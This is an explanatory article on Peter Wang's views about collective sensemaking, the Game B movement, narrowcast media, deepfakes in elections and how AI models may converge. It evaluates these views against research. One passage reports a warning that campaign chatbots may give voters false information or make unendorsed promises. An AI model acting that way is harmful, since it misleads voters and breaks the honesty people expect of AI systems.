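# Peter Wang on collective sensemaking, information ecosystems and AI

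## Who is Peter Wang, and what does he mean by sensemaking?

Peter Wang is a software entrepreneur who co-founded the Python company Anaconda. Since at least 2017 he has also argued in public about how digital networks affect people's ability to think together. He focuses on sensemaking, or turning large amounts of information into a model of the world that can guide action. He cares most about collective sensemaking, where members of a group rely on one another's knowledge and judgement because nobody can check everything alone. Wang thinks social media has damaged that ability and that artificial intelligence makes the problem more serious. He has developed most of his argument on podcasts, and much of it draws on his work in software.

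### A career in open-source software

Wang grew up, by his own account, as a "nerdy Chinese immigrant" in the American Bible Belt, about 40 miles from the site of the 1925 Scopes trial over the teaching of evolution. As a teenager he defended evolution to friends who wanted to convert him. According to PyData's speaker profile, *Peter Wang*, he took a degree in physics at Cornell and then wrote scientific and commercial software for geophysics, medical imaging and financial risk. He co-founded Continuum Analytics, later renamed Anaconda, which distributes the programming language Python with add-on packages that data scientists use. Wang was its chief technology officer in 2019 and its chief executive in 2023. He is now chief AI and innovation officer and runs the firm's AI Incubator, according to Anaconda's *Peter Wang*.

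Outside the company, he helped create the PyData conferences and, according to Software Heritage's *Peter Wang*, co-founded NumFOCUS, a non-profit that supports open-source scientific software. He also sits on the board of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of products built to capture attention. Its *Team and Board* lists him there beside co-founder Tristan Harris.

Wang's software work matters to his social argument because he met a small version of the same problem there. In October 2019, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 16*, he said there were about a hundred thousand Python packages and no central authority to vouch for any of them. Programmers choose packages by counting downloads or looking for recent activity, but both signals are misleading. For example, a small library that does one thing well may look dead because it has needed no changes for years.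 Approval counts are also unreliable, since three stars from eminent programmers may mean more than ten thousand from a professor's students. Wang said that curation becomes the hard part once options are abundant.

Wang saw another mismatch here: volunteers write and maintain much of this code as a kind of gift, while people whose salaries depend on it complain that it is broken. He described the gap between these two economies as the point where his job meets his thinking about civilisation.

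### The Game B circle

Wang developed that thinking alongside a small movement called Game B, founded by Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall. Rutt is a former technology executive who chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complexity science, and Hall is an entrepreneur and former trustee of the institute. They call the present social order "Game A" and think it rewards competition and extraction. The movement is named after the successor they hope for, which is still undefined but would avoid Game A's failures.

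Rutt told the history of Game B in a podcast episode, Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*. He began to think the system was rotten around 1994, while he was a senior executive at a multinational publisher. Around 2008 he and Hall talked for three or four hours and found that they agreed. In 2012 Rutt circulated a 64-page document of ideas, and that September eight or nine people met in Staunton, Virginia, and decided to start a political party. The Emancipation Party went public within months, with proposals that included a "citizenship wage", much the same as a universal basic income. Game B was at first a whiteboard drawing of a way to bring recruits into the party. The group then concluded that legislation was too narrow a tool, and Game B became the project in place of the party.

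In a May 2026 conversation with Rutt, *EP 343 Worldviews*, Wang traced the origin to Rutt and Hall asking when being a good guy became "a sucker's bet". Rutt repeated the phrase and said that something must be deeply wrong with a society where that is true.

A simple example, which economists call a public goods game, shows what the phrase means. The numbers are illustrative and not Wang's. Ten people have 10 coins each, and each person can put coins into a pot. A banker doubles the pot and divides it equally among all ten, including those who gave nothing.

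- If everyone gives everything, the pot of 100 becomes 200 and each person ends with 20.
- If one person keeps his coins, the pot of 90 becomes 180. Everyone receives 18, and the one who held back has 28.
- If only one person gives, the pot of 10 becomes 20. Everyone receives 2, so the giver ends with 2 and the others with 12.
- If nobody gives, everyone stays at 10.

Each coin given returns only a fifth of a coin to the giver, so giving all ten leaves a player 8 coins worse off whatever the others do. The player ends with 20 coins instead of 28 if everyone else gives, and 2 instead of 10 if no one else does. But the group gains a coin overall for every coin given. Keeping the coins is what the Game B circle calls defection, a private gain at the expense of a group that does better when everyone cooperates.

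Hall's account of Game A depends on how this temptation changes as groups grow. He starts from Dunbar's number, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that a person can keep track of about 150 others. In groups below that size, people deal with each other repeatedly and remember who cheated. If our ten players met every week and stopped giving once anyone held back, a cheat would collect 28 in the first week and 10 in the second, for a total of 38, while two honest weeks would have brought 40. Among strangers, nobody remembers who cheated, so there is no such penalty. Hall thinks that past Dunbar's limit, people slide towards always defecting.

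Formal hierarchies, he says, let societies grow far beyond 150 anyway and overrun the small groups around them, but each hierarchy has built-in failures that eventually bring it down. Game B would be a way of living at large scale without that collapse. Wang himself emphasized mobility in 2026. Modern systems let people move their money and identities, so defectors can gather and keep what they took. In the coin game, such a defector is the player who joins a new table of givers each week and takes 28 every time.

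Hall probably claims too much for small groups. Repeated play makes cooperation possible, but it does not guarantee it: ten people who all keep their coins every week are also stuck, since no one gains by being the first to give. Game B's own history is an awkward case. Rutt told Denizen that the original community split into factions and fell apart in rancour with "maybe a hundred people at the most", and he saw the irony in a group that meant to redesign civilisation and could not run itself. One quarrel was over whether to rebuild institutions or to work on oneself first. A hundred is under Dunbar's limit, and Rutt insisted that everyone involved was good-hearted. (Much of the group's life was online, with meetings in Virginia every six weeks, so it was never quite the village that Hall has in mind.)

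Rutt answered his own criticism by saying that they had never discussed governance, had assumed it would emerge, and had spent much of the time since thinking about it. Both founders now say that institutions and individuals have to change together. They have learned a lesson, but they have not yet shown that they can do better.

Others have complained that nobody can say what Game B is. Rutt died on 27 May 2026, and a reader commenting on the obituary by Rowson (2026) in *howdy on the other side* recalled an evening when Rutt's friends demanded that he explain it. The movement's wiki, which Rowson quotes, calls Game B a "memetic tag" for many projects and denies that it is an ideology. Hall defended the looseness to Denizen, saying that a definition misleads people who want to stop thinking but gives others direction, as stars do for a sailor. This is reasonable for people still exploring,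 but less useful to anyone who wants to know whether the project is succeeding, because so little would count as failure.

Wang was not a founder. He said in 2019 that he had met Hall a couple of years earlier, at a conference where Wang spoke about what he called "the making of sense". That puts the meeting around 2017, about four years after the first group's series of meetings in Virginia. The same year he published an essay in Rally Point Journal, and he later made a series for The Stoa, an online discussion forum.

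His commitment to Game B has been conditional. When Rutt spoke in 2019 of a "winning strategy" for building the movement, Wang objected to the word "winning" because he did not want to sound as if the two of them planned to take over the world. He said the aim was a better architecture for people to build shared values and meaning. Rutt redefined winning as having a safe space to develop an alternative that avoids Game A's failures, and Wang agreed. By 2023 he was using the terms "Game A" and "Game B" unprompted, and in 2026 he explained what he thought had gone wrong at the heart of Game A. He shares the movement's vocabulary and many of its beliefs, but none of this shows that he helped to organise it, and he credits the founding question to Rutt and Hall.

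Wang's friendship with Rutt is much easier to document. Rutt had him on his show in October 2019, April 2023, January 2025 and May 2026. In the 2023 episode (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 092*), Rutt called Wang a dear friend he talked with regularly, and said they had settled on the topic the day before. He also named Wang's outlook "Wangism", to Wang's mock dismay.

The record of Wang's social thought consists mainly of conversations with sympathetic hosts. Rutt pushes back, sometimes hard, but he is a friend and shares most of Wang's premises. Wang also improvises. In 2023 he said that his line about meaning coming from consequential choices, which had struck Rutt, began as a riff during another podcast. Ideas he repeats over several years therefore deserve more weight than his exact wording in any one episode.

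### Two senses of sensemaking

Sensemaking is one of Wang's recurring ideas. In 2019 Rutt remarked that people threw the word around a lot and asked Wang to define it. Wang began with the usual definition, that people need new tools to work out what is going on. He said the world had become volatile and confusing, and the few newspapers and television networks that once filtered it had lost their influence. Even plain facts, such as who fired the missile that brought down an airliner, had become hard to establish.

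He then distinguished two senses of the word. The first is what he thinks most people do most of the time. They take in far more than they can hold and compress it until it fits the stories already in their heads, or at least does not clash with them. They want the news not to offend or surprise them, or make them feel they have been living a lie. The second sense is an aspiration, in which people build models good enough to feed what Wang calls a cybernetic loop, a cycle of sensing, predicting, acting and checking the result, so that their actions lead to outcomes they want.

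A woman might hear that the river near her house will flood tonight. In the first sense of sensemaking, she asks whether the warning sounds like the sort of thing the council always says. If she thinks the council exaggerates, she treats the warning as one more example and goes to bed. In the second sense, she looks at the gauge upstream, guesses how high the water will come, and carries the carpets upstairs. In the morning she compares the waterline with her guess, and next time she trusts the gauge a little more or less. Both versions simplify a messy situation, which no one can avoid doing. Wang described human beings in both 2019 and 2026 as narrow-band sensors "with a preference for structure". But only in the second version can something outside her head correct the result.

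Wang offered no evidence in that exchange for how many people fall on each side, and his claim shifted. He first attributed the self-deception to human beings in general, then a minute later to "the vast majority", which leaves room for a better-calibrated minority that presumably includes the speakers. The first claim is more modest and easier to believe, and the remedy it suggests is better shared checks. The second is somewhat condescending and makes it easier to argue for rule by the few who see clearly.

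Rutt took this as a contrast between Enlightenment and pre-Enlightenment thinking. He answered that there is a single reality, that people can learn more and more about it even if they never learn it all, and that the Enlightenment's tools exist to bring our models into line with it. He was alarmed that people on both left and right were abandoning those tools for inherited beliefs that felt comfortable.

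The two men are closer than this makes them sound. Wang told Rutt in 2026 that he too believes in a shared reality that carries on when he is asleep. But Rutt judges a model by whether it matches the world, while Wang judges it by whether it lets people act well in the world, which probably reflects a physicist's habits. Wang likes to point out that physicists drop Newton's mechanics when they turn to chemistry without calling Newton wrong, because every model has a range in which it is useful. Hall is further from Rutt than Wang is. He described the Enlightenment project to Denizen as an attempt to school everyone into one giant model of reality, and thought the effort of keeping everybody on it limits how far such a society can grow.

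A model can be useful without being true, though, as an example Wang gave in 2023 shows. A medieval mason could spend his life on a cathedral that his children would not see finished, and find meaning in it, because his religious worldview connected his daily work to something larger. Wang's point was that the worldview did not have to be objectively correct to do this. It organised thousands of people for generations, which made it a very successful model by the test of coordinated action, but we can't infer from that success whether it was true. A group can therefore pass Wang's test while holding false beliefs, unless the loop includes some check on the beliefs themselves as well as on coordination.

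The academic use of the word is older and different. Karl Weick, the organisational theorist who made it common in management research with *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), used it for the way people construct a plausible account of events they are already caught up in, often in retrospect. He held that plausibility matters more than accuracy. His meaning resembles Wang's first sense but doesn't imply criticism. Wang's second sense, which involves control loops, comes from engineering.

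Neither of Wang's definitions requires a group, but longer loops do. A baby, he said in 2023, knows only that sugar is sweet and that some things hurt. The more a person understands, the further ahead and the further away she can trace the consequences of her actions, and she soon reaches the limit of what one mind can follow. Beyond that limit she needs other people. Wang told The Jim Rutt Show that people who trust one another can use other people's cognition to run those loops. The woman by the river has never inspected the gauge upstream. She relies on whoever reads it, and if she stops believing them, she has only what she can see from her window.

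## Why does Wang think societies are losing a shared picture of the world?

The woman by the river can act on a flood warning because she trusts whoever reads the gauge, but her street can act on it together only if her neighbours have heard the warning too. Wang thinks societies are losing both this trust and this shared knowledge. Digital networks send each person different information, so people no longer know what their neighbours have seen. Powerful people also cheat openly and keep what they gain, which makes relying on others look naive. Wang began making the argument about networks in 2019 and made the one about cheating mainly in 2026.

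### More information than anyone can attend to

On The Jim Rutt Show in 2019, Wang thought that digital networks were beyond human capacity to handle. Rutt had asked whether they were any different from earlier media, which people had learned to cope with. He pointed out that swindlers exploited the printing press, early newspapers were full of advertisements for quack medicines, and spam soon swamped email, but each time people learned fairly quickly to ignore most of the rubbish.

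His reason was that networks can now carry enough information to imitate reality convincingly. Bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry, used to be too scarce for that. But eyes and ears have limits. Beyond a certain number of pixels and frames per second a video looks real, and beyond a certain bit rate a recorded voice sounds as if the speaker were in the room. Networks have passed both points, and attention is now what's scarce. Someone with two free hours in the evening can watch eight fifteen-minute programmes. If only eight exist, she sees them all, but if there are eight million, whoever picks her eight has a great deal of influence over what she thinks is going on.

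Wang had already faced the objection that critics such as Neil Postman said all this about television. He answered that television broadcast the same message to millions of people, whereas social media "narrowcasts" a message tailored to each person, which he thought made people much easier to manipulate. Political campaigns have since moved further towards tailored messages. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign does not endorse. Rivals and reporters can at least hear a false promise made in a television advert. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, says that the data AI companies gathered during the 2026 American midterms will help them aim future adverts at "hyper-specific audiences".

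Wang doesn't think broadcasting was a golden age. Later in the same 2019 conversation, he blamed about sixty years of mass media for replacing local ties with celebrities and brands. Rutt added that the few editors who set the agenda in 1975 kept out a lot of nonsense, but would probably have kept out gay liberation too. Broadcasters also assumed that everyone was paying attention, which, according to UX Magazine, "was never true in the first place". The most defensible version of Wang's claim is therefore that broadcasting weakened local life but left people with some common reference points, which narrowcasting is now removing.

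This can happen without anyone manipulating people. *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers* (2021) shows in a theoretical economic model that limited attention alone can produce echo chambers when people choose which sources to follow. For example, a vegetarian with ten minutes to find a restaurant has good reason to read reviews by other vegetarians. If everyone chooses sources this way, groups drift into separate conversations even though nobody is biased or lying.

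Experiments on real feeds give mixed results. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made people's views on some issues more conservative, but switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change measurably altered how much people disliked the other party. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues did find such a change. They used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, warming when people saw less hostility and cooling when they saw more.

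A change of two points in ten days is small, though it might add up over years. The bigger problem for Wang is that the hostility of the posts seems to matter more than the tailoring. But neither experiment tests his contrast between broadcast and narrowcast media. Even a chronological feed is narrowcast, because each user follows different people, and researchers can't randomly assign half a country to watch only three television channels.

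### Knowing what other people know

In 2026 Wang added a point that doesn't depend on anyone's opinions changing. He told Rutt that a group's joint attention, where many people attend to the same thing and know that the others are too, is a scarce resource. He said companies understand this, which is why nobody wastes an hour that all the senior executives have set aside. An Amber Alert, which American authorities send to every phone in an area after a child abduction, creates joint attention across a city. If one person watches a television channel and another follows a YouTuber, each may be well informed, but neither knows what the other knows.

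Suppose a river will top its bank tonight unless at least sixty people come out with sandbags. A hundred residents are willing to help, but each will go only if she expects enough of the others to go. If a siren sounds, everyone hears it and knows that everyone else heard it, so they go. If each resident instead gets the same warning as a private message, all hundred know about the flood but none knows whether the others do, and they may well all stay at home. The residents learn the same true facts either way, but only the siren gives them what game theorists call common knowledge. Fact-checking would therefore not fix what worries Wang here, because a society could hold only true beliefs and still be unable to act on them.

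Wang offered no measurements, and most misinformation researchers study what people believe, seldom what they think others believe. One exception is *The Perception Gap* (2019), for which the non-profit More in Common surveyed about 2,100 Americans. Democrats and Republicans guessed on average that 55% of their opponents held extreme views, but the true figure was about 30%. This fits Wang's complaint that people don't know what other people think. But we can't tell whether the gap has grown without a similar survey from 1975, when Americans shared three television channels and may have misjudged one another just as badly.

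### Why trusting other people comes to seem foolish

Wang's account of trust starts from his 2023 argument that a choice feels meaningful only if the person who makes it can see what it led to. He told The Jim Rutt Show that "you better make some friends", because the longer loops between choices and their consequences depend on other people's judgement.

Rutt had described how this works four years earlier. A friend from his home town emailed to ask whether a story about federal gun control was real. Rutt spent five minutes checking and told him it was, which the friend could not easily have found out for himself. Wang remarked that the same answer from him would have been worthless to the man, because most of the signal was the trust between the two friends.

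By 2026 he thought this kind of borrowing was breaking down. He said that even with a physics degree and experience building software companies, he did not think he understood the world, and he wondered what hope anyone had without thinking together with others. That requires trust, but people at every level see those they should trust preying on them. He gave the examples of a pastor who buys private jets with the collection money and a "cash-for-pardon" case in which, by his account, a convicted man paid President Trump and kept billions. Wang said the harm went well beyond the money, because people who see that justice no longer applies have less reason to belong to a large country at all. He compared the voters who backed Trump and Bernie Sanders in 2016 to wounded animals, which know they are hurt but not how it happened. People who can no longer tell which efforts will succeed turn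 to betting or tarot, or dream of farming, where they could at least blame a failed crop on the weather.

Laboratory evidence supports part of this. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, had 240 students play a game much like the coin game in groups of four. Contributions fell over successive rounds when nobody could punish free riders, and rose when players could pay to fine them. So unpunished defection discourages cooperation, at least over small sums. Wang's conclusion goes further, though, because refusing to pay into a pot is different from refusing to believe what someone tells you. A president's corruption doesn't make the river gauge wrong, so to distrust the reading, people must suspect that whoever takes it is involved in the corruption or owes his job to someone who is. That does happen, but Wang did not explain under what conditions.

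The timing suggests that narrowcasting cannot be the only cause. In Gallup's surveys, about 70% of Americans trusted newspapers, television and radio in the 1970s, and 28% did in 2025. The figure had already fallen to 50% by 2005, when Facebook was a year old and open only to students, so roughly half the decline came before social media could have caused it. Wang's argument about defection could explain some of the decline, but so could growing partisanship and the rise of cable news and talk radio.

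### The argument over deepfakes

The sharpest disagreement in the 2019 conversation was about deepfakes, realistic AI-generated images, videos or recordings of things that never happened. Rutt had worried about them a year before, but he had not heard of a single serious case since then and thought people might be developing a resistance to them. Wang had worried too, and had downloaded the software. He asked Rutt how he knew that no deepfake had fooled him. Rutt admitted that he couldn't be certain, but thought forensic experts would have caught at least one widespread fake by then. Wang replied that the detectors are themselves neural networks, and forgers can use them to train their software to make better fakes.

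Rutt said the most successful fake story of 2016, that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump, got 20 million views. He could not prove it, but he thought a similar story would not do nearly as well in 2020, just as few people still fell for letters from Nigerian princes. Wang was less hopeful. He recalled a man who had set up a website of invented stories to tease his conservative friends and ended up with a large audience and a business selling adverts.

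Rutt was right on the narrow question. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites in the 2020 US Election*, examined 7.5 million website visits by 1,151 American adults. They found that 26% of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy site during the 2020 campaign, compared with 44% in 2016. Facebook sent fewer users to such sites than it had in 2016, which may explain part of the decline, so people did not necessarily become less gullible.

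Benkler and colleagues (2020), in *Mail-In Voter Fraud*, analysed 55,000 news stories and five million tweets about the big falsehood of 2020, supposed fraud in postal voting. They concluded that Trump and the mass media that covered him had driven the story, and that social media played a secondary part. Millions of people believed it, which counts against Rutt's idea of an immune system, and they got it largely by broadcast, which is a problem for Wang's account.

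Deepfakes have so far had less effect than people feared. Election officials expected an "AI apocalypse" in 2024, but The American Prospect (2026) reports that the fakes voters encountered, such as a robocall imitating Joe Biden before the New Hampshire primary, had limited impact. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also describes deceptive uses of AI in the 2024 elections as more limited than researchers had expected.

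The best measurements come from *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, for which Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a deepfake detector over 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week around the vote. It flagged 5.9% of the images. Most of the political deepfakes were on X, where deepfakes made up 7.9% of images but drew only 0.5% of views, so the average fake got roughly a seventeenth of the views of the average real image. Politically harmful fakes drew 0.1% of views. However, realistic fabricated images that could pass for news photographs were rarer but got more views than most other political fakes.

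This study also partly answers Wang's question about how anyone would know. The researchers tested their detector on 1,057 real images and 163 fakes, all checked by hand. It correctly identified 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes. Correcting for those error rates raises the estimated share of fakes from 5.9% to about 6.6%, so researchers can estimate how common fakes are without catching each one. But they checked the test images using reverse image searches and metadata, so a fake that passed both checks would not have been labelled as fake in the test. Wang's worry still applies to the best forgeries, though it would take a great many of them to change the overall picture.

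Individuals are in a worse position than researchers. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most popular chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video in tests, even when they had made the material themselves. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which people rated deepfakes as at least as credible as real videos. Even the forensics specialist Hany Farid, quoted by KEYT, at first missed the small-print disclosure on an AI video of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas.

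Talarico's campaign was a fair test of AI-generated political adverts. Walker (2026) reports in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that American campaigns and their allies had spent more than $137 million on them by October 2026. PolitiFact described one in which a lifelike Talarico appears to declare that Jesus was "a radical feminist". He was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. Javaid (2026) concludes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the adverts did not sway voters. However, Talarico's victory alone can't show how he would have done without them.

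*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research finding that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change any one candidate's popularity. Labels may not help much. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that when a foundation run by American political consultants put AI disclaimers on a mixture of real and fake videos, the disclaimers made viewers significantly more distrustful of what they saw. People do seem to have the immune system Rutt described, but it also makes them distrust real videos. This loss of trust is closer to what Wang said in 2019 than the election results are, because his main fear was that people would no longer know what to believe.

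### Digital vassals

When Rutt said that people would adapt, Wang asked how, since most people were not going to learn to debug machine-learning code. He expected people who had been fooled a few times by frauds and fakes to switch off their devices and stop trusting anything digital. They would become "digital vassals", dependent on a technically skilled class and easy for others to control. Rutt wasn't sure that this would be so bad. Some of his childhood friends had nothing to do with Facebook, and he thought that staying away might be better than falling for one deception after another. Wang answered that people who opt out of the information system also give up governing themselves.

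Rutt's best reply was that they might govern themselves differently, by believing only what they learn face to face. His example was Italy's Five Star Movement, which organised through local meetings across the country. It won about a third of the vote in 2018, which shows that people outside the established media can gain power. But the movement grew out of a comedian's blog, arranged its meetings on a website and let members vote online, so it mixed what Rutt calls strong links (face-to-face ties) with weak links (online ones), as Rutt himself favoured. Wang liked the idea too, but doubted that meetings alone could compete with digital networks for people's time.

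People are withdrawing from the news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, found that 40% sometimes or often avoid it, up from 29% in 2017. The most common reason was that it puts them in a bad mood, and some said they could do nothing with the information. Wang would expect the second reason, because these people can't act on what they learn and see the consequences. But few of them seem to have given up screens because they were defrauded. Trust in the news had also stayed at 40% for three years, which suggests it is low but stable. And people who avoid the news may still vote, or ask a friend like Rutt what is happening.

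### Are people to blame?

In 2019 Wang said that most people demand "that reality conforms to their models" more than they make their models conform to reality. He and Rutt agreed that the Pope story would not have fooled men like them. In 2026 he insisted that everyone has agency and that the choice to live authentically lies within each person. He said the destructive side of Game A is the sum of our "micro-abdications", the countless small moments when people keep swiping and let themselves react instead of choosing.

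The two views can fit together, since the first describes a habit and the second is that people can break it. The later version is kinder in one respect, because Wang spoke of "our" abdications and admitted that the world baffles him too. But he also called the abdications cowardice, which seems harsh given his own account of how hard the world is to understand. Rutt immediately pointed out that Instagram has perhaps a thousand psychologists working to keep people on it.

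Wang's blame also fits poorly with the coin game. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American students what it would take for them to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, they wanted $59 to leave on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. Each student sees that quitting alone means missing out without changing anything, just as a player who gives all her coins alone ends up with 2. The students are not avoiding a choice, because they have no way to quit together, and courage would not give them one.

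The 2019 claim is condescending and only half right. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting False News and Doubting True News*, pooled 67 articles reporting experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They doubted news that went against their politics more than news that suited them, by 0.78 standard deviations, so Wang has identified a real bias. But this bias did not make them noticeably worse at telling true from false, and they erred more towards doubting true stories than believing false ones. Headlines in an experiment are simpler than life, and participants know they are being tested. Still, most people seem to be better judges than Wang allowed in 2019, and they may most need good reasons to believe true news.

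## How does Wang think AI changes collective reasoning?

Wang thinks AI matters to collective reasoning because people can take in very little of the world at once and depend on simplified versions of it. Friends, newspapers and scientific theories have long provided these. AI systems now provide them too, and produce them faster than anyone can check. By 2026 Wang was saying that this could change groups much more than it changes individuals.

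### Narrow-band sensors and the flight computer

Wang calls human beings "narrow-band sensors", a term from engineering, where a narrow-band receiver picks up only a thin slice of the signals around it. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Peter Wang on AI, Copyright, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in December 2024 and released the next month, Wang said people like structure because it compresses experience and lets them make the most of limited attention. Scientific theory does this especially well. Engineers can't measure the air around a spy plane at three times the speed of sound, but they can calculate how it will flow and then see whether the plane flies. Wang compared the scientific revolution to the moment when a pilot enters cloud and has to trust the instruments over his own sense of balance.

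Rutt took the comparison a step further. Even the best pilot, he said, could not keep an F-22 fighter in the air for five seconds without its computer. Wang added that designers had made the F-16 unstable on purpose decades earlier. The flight computer in such a plane runs a cybernetic loop many times a second, adjusting the control surfaces to keep the aircraft under control. Wang pointed out that early computers ran loops like this to keep guns steady on rolling battleships. The pilot moves the stick, the plane turns, and he feels that he is flying it. Wang called the term for this, fly-by-wire, "a pleasant fiction" that flatters the pilot. (The name is more prosaic than that, since it refers to the electrical wires that replaced rods and cables.)

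Wang worries that information systems are starting to outpace people in the same way. A video feed, for example, records what someone watches, predicts what will keep her watching, shows it and checks whether she stayed. She chooses every video herself and may never notice how much the feed has steered her.

The comparison is helpful, but it also shows that the main danger comes from someone else choosing the loop's goal, rather than from the loop's speed. A fighter pilot still decides where to go, and everyone involved wants the plane to stay up. The company behind a feed, however, may earn more by keeping the viewer awake until two in the morning, which she doesn't want.

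Wang's practical advice deals with part of this. On High Signal's *What Comes After Code?* in February 2025, he said that people should supply the context and decide what needs doing, let the language model work out how, and then check the result. He advised software teams to put their checks wherever someone who doesn't know the code can still tell whether it passed or failed. Such checks work well for a database query, but it is much harder to write a pass-or-fail test for whether a country has reasoned well about immigration.

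### The quarrel over ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quantifies how narrow the human band is, estimating that the senses gather about a billion bits of information a second while human behaviour gets through only about ten. Rutt had just read the paper and thought it supported what Wang had been saying. Wang, who was skimming it as they talked, called it "not even wrong", a physicist's phrase for a claim framed in the wrong terms altogether. He objected that the experiments gave people only two choices, so each response could convey at most one bit.

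His counterexample was the invasion of France in 1944. The Allies built a fake army of rubber tanks near Dover, under General Patton, to convince the Germans that the landing would come at Calais rather than Normandy. Churchill could have named the real site in one word, but a huge amount of planning lay behind that word, and Wang thought it was a mistake to count it as one bit. Rutt replied that both men were right, because the Germans needed only one bit, and their officers would have used everything they knew about war to turn it into orders.

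Wang was wrong about the experiments. Zheng and Meister reviewed measurements from most of a century, and few involved a choice between two options. A fast typist strikes ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives a rate of about ten bits a second. A champion who studies a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded takes in about 65 bits, or 12 a second. Some activities have higher rates, including reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, so ten is a rough figure.

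The researchers also leave out differences that don't matter to the task. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), for example, pressing a key harder adds nothing to the count because the text stays the same. This is close to Gregory Bateson's definition of information as "a difference that makes a difference", which Wang offered as an alternative.

Claude Shannon's measure of information also takes account of what the listener already believes. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives his formula for average uncertainty, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. Applied to Churchill's answer, it gives:

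- If the Germans think Calais and Normandy equally likely, a truthful answer carries 1 bit.
- If they are already 90% sure of Calais, it carries 0.47 bits on average. Hearing "Calais" would give them only 0.15 bits, but hearing "Normandy" would give them 3.3.

The rubber tanks therefore changed how much information the word "Normandy" would carry.

Wang is right that the formula leaves out what is at stake. Suppose the Germans would lose 100 tanks by guarding the wrong coast. If they are 90% sure of Calais, they guard Calais and are wrong one time in ten, so a reliable answer saves them ten tanks on average. If they would lose 10,000 tanks, the same answer saves a thousand on average but still carries 0.47 bits. *Information Theory and Cognition* describes a related gap between information theory, which deals with whole sets of possible messages, and a mind, which has to deal with the particular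 message it receives.

The paper supports Wang's larger argument more than he acknowledged. The host of High Signal mentioned a chatbot from the French company Mistral that wrote 1,100 tokens, or roughly 800 words, a second. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person needs more than three minutes to read one second of its output, and longer to check it. Zheng and Meister expect people to stay out of the way of much faster machines, as snails should stay off highways. People can stay out of the way of driverless cars, but doing the same in politics would make them the digital vassals Wang feared in 2019.

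Rutt suggested that although people can't think at more bits per second, they can make each idea carry more information. For him, the word "complexity" brings to mind a whole body of science, while some of his friends use it to mean "complicated". Richer ideas help a group only if its members attach the same ideas to their words. Large language models store an enormous number of such ideas, and Wang was struck by evidence that different models store them in much the same way.

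### Are the big models becoming one model?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that AI models organise information more similarly as they improve. A model turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar items usually get similar numbers. To compare two models, the researchers found each item's nearest neighbours in both and calculated the share that matched. A score of 1 means all the neighbours match. With ten neighbours among a thousand items, chance alone would give about 0.01.

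Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that handled more tasks resembled one another more closely. They also used Wikipedia pictures and captions to compare vision models with language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the items it represented as similar matched those of the vision models, even when it had learned from text alone. But the score reached only 0.16, and the researchers don't know whether the remaining gap is noise or reflects real differences between the models.

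They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task, larger models are better at finding good representations, and training favours simple solutions. Wang explained the last cause with drawings of a dog. A huge model could represent a dog far more richly than a small model, like an oil painting beside a kindergartner's ovals and legs. But if the ovals are good enough, both models start from them, and the larger one later adds breeds such as Great Danes and Pomeranians.

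Later research has confirmed part of the finding. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. They shuffled the pairs of items to measure how much similarity arises by chance, and counted only the similarity above that level. The trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared, but different models still placed the same items near each other. The researchers called this version of the hypothesis "Aristotelian", a name Rutt had said he would have preferred when he and Wang discussed the original paper.

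*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) answers that the correction may have removed the overall trend because of how it treats the best match among a model's many layers. Wider convergence is therefore still an open question, but the agreement about neighbours looks solid.

It is harder to establish what the models are converging on. Huh and colleagues think it is a statistical model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but finds no good reason for this Platonic interpretation. Wang instead thinks the models come to reflect the human record because they all learn from it. In 2025 he predicted on High Signal that the leading models would become basically one model of human knowledge, mostly in English, with little from languages with few texts online.

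Shared data explains well why language models are similar, but it doesn't easily explain why a model trained only on pictures agrees with one trained only on text. Huh and colleagues also worked out which colours tend to appear together in photographs and which appear together in writing. Both gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, close to the one people perceive. The world itself probably accounts for some of this agreement, because photographers don't decide what colour grass is, even if, as Wang could reply, people choose what to photograph as well as what to write.

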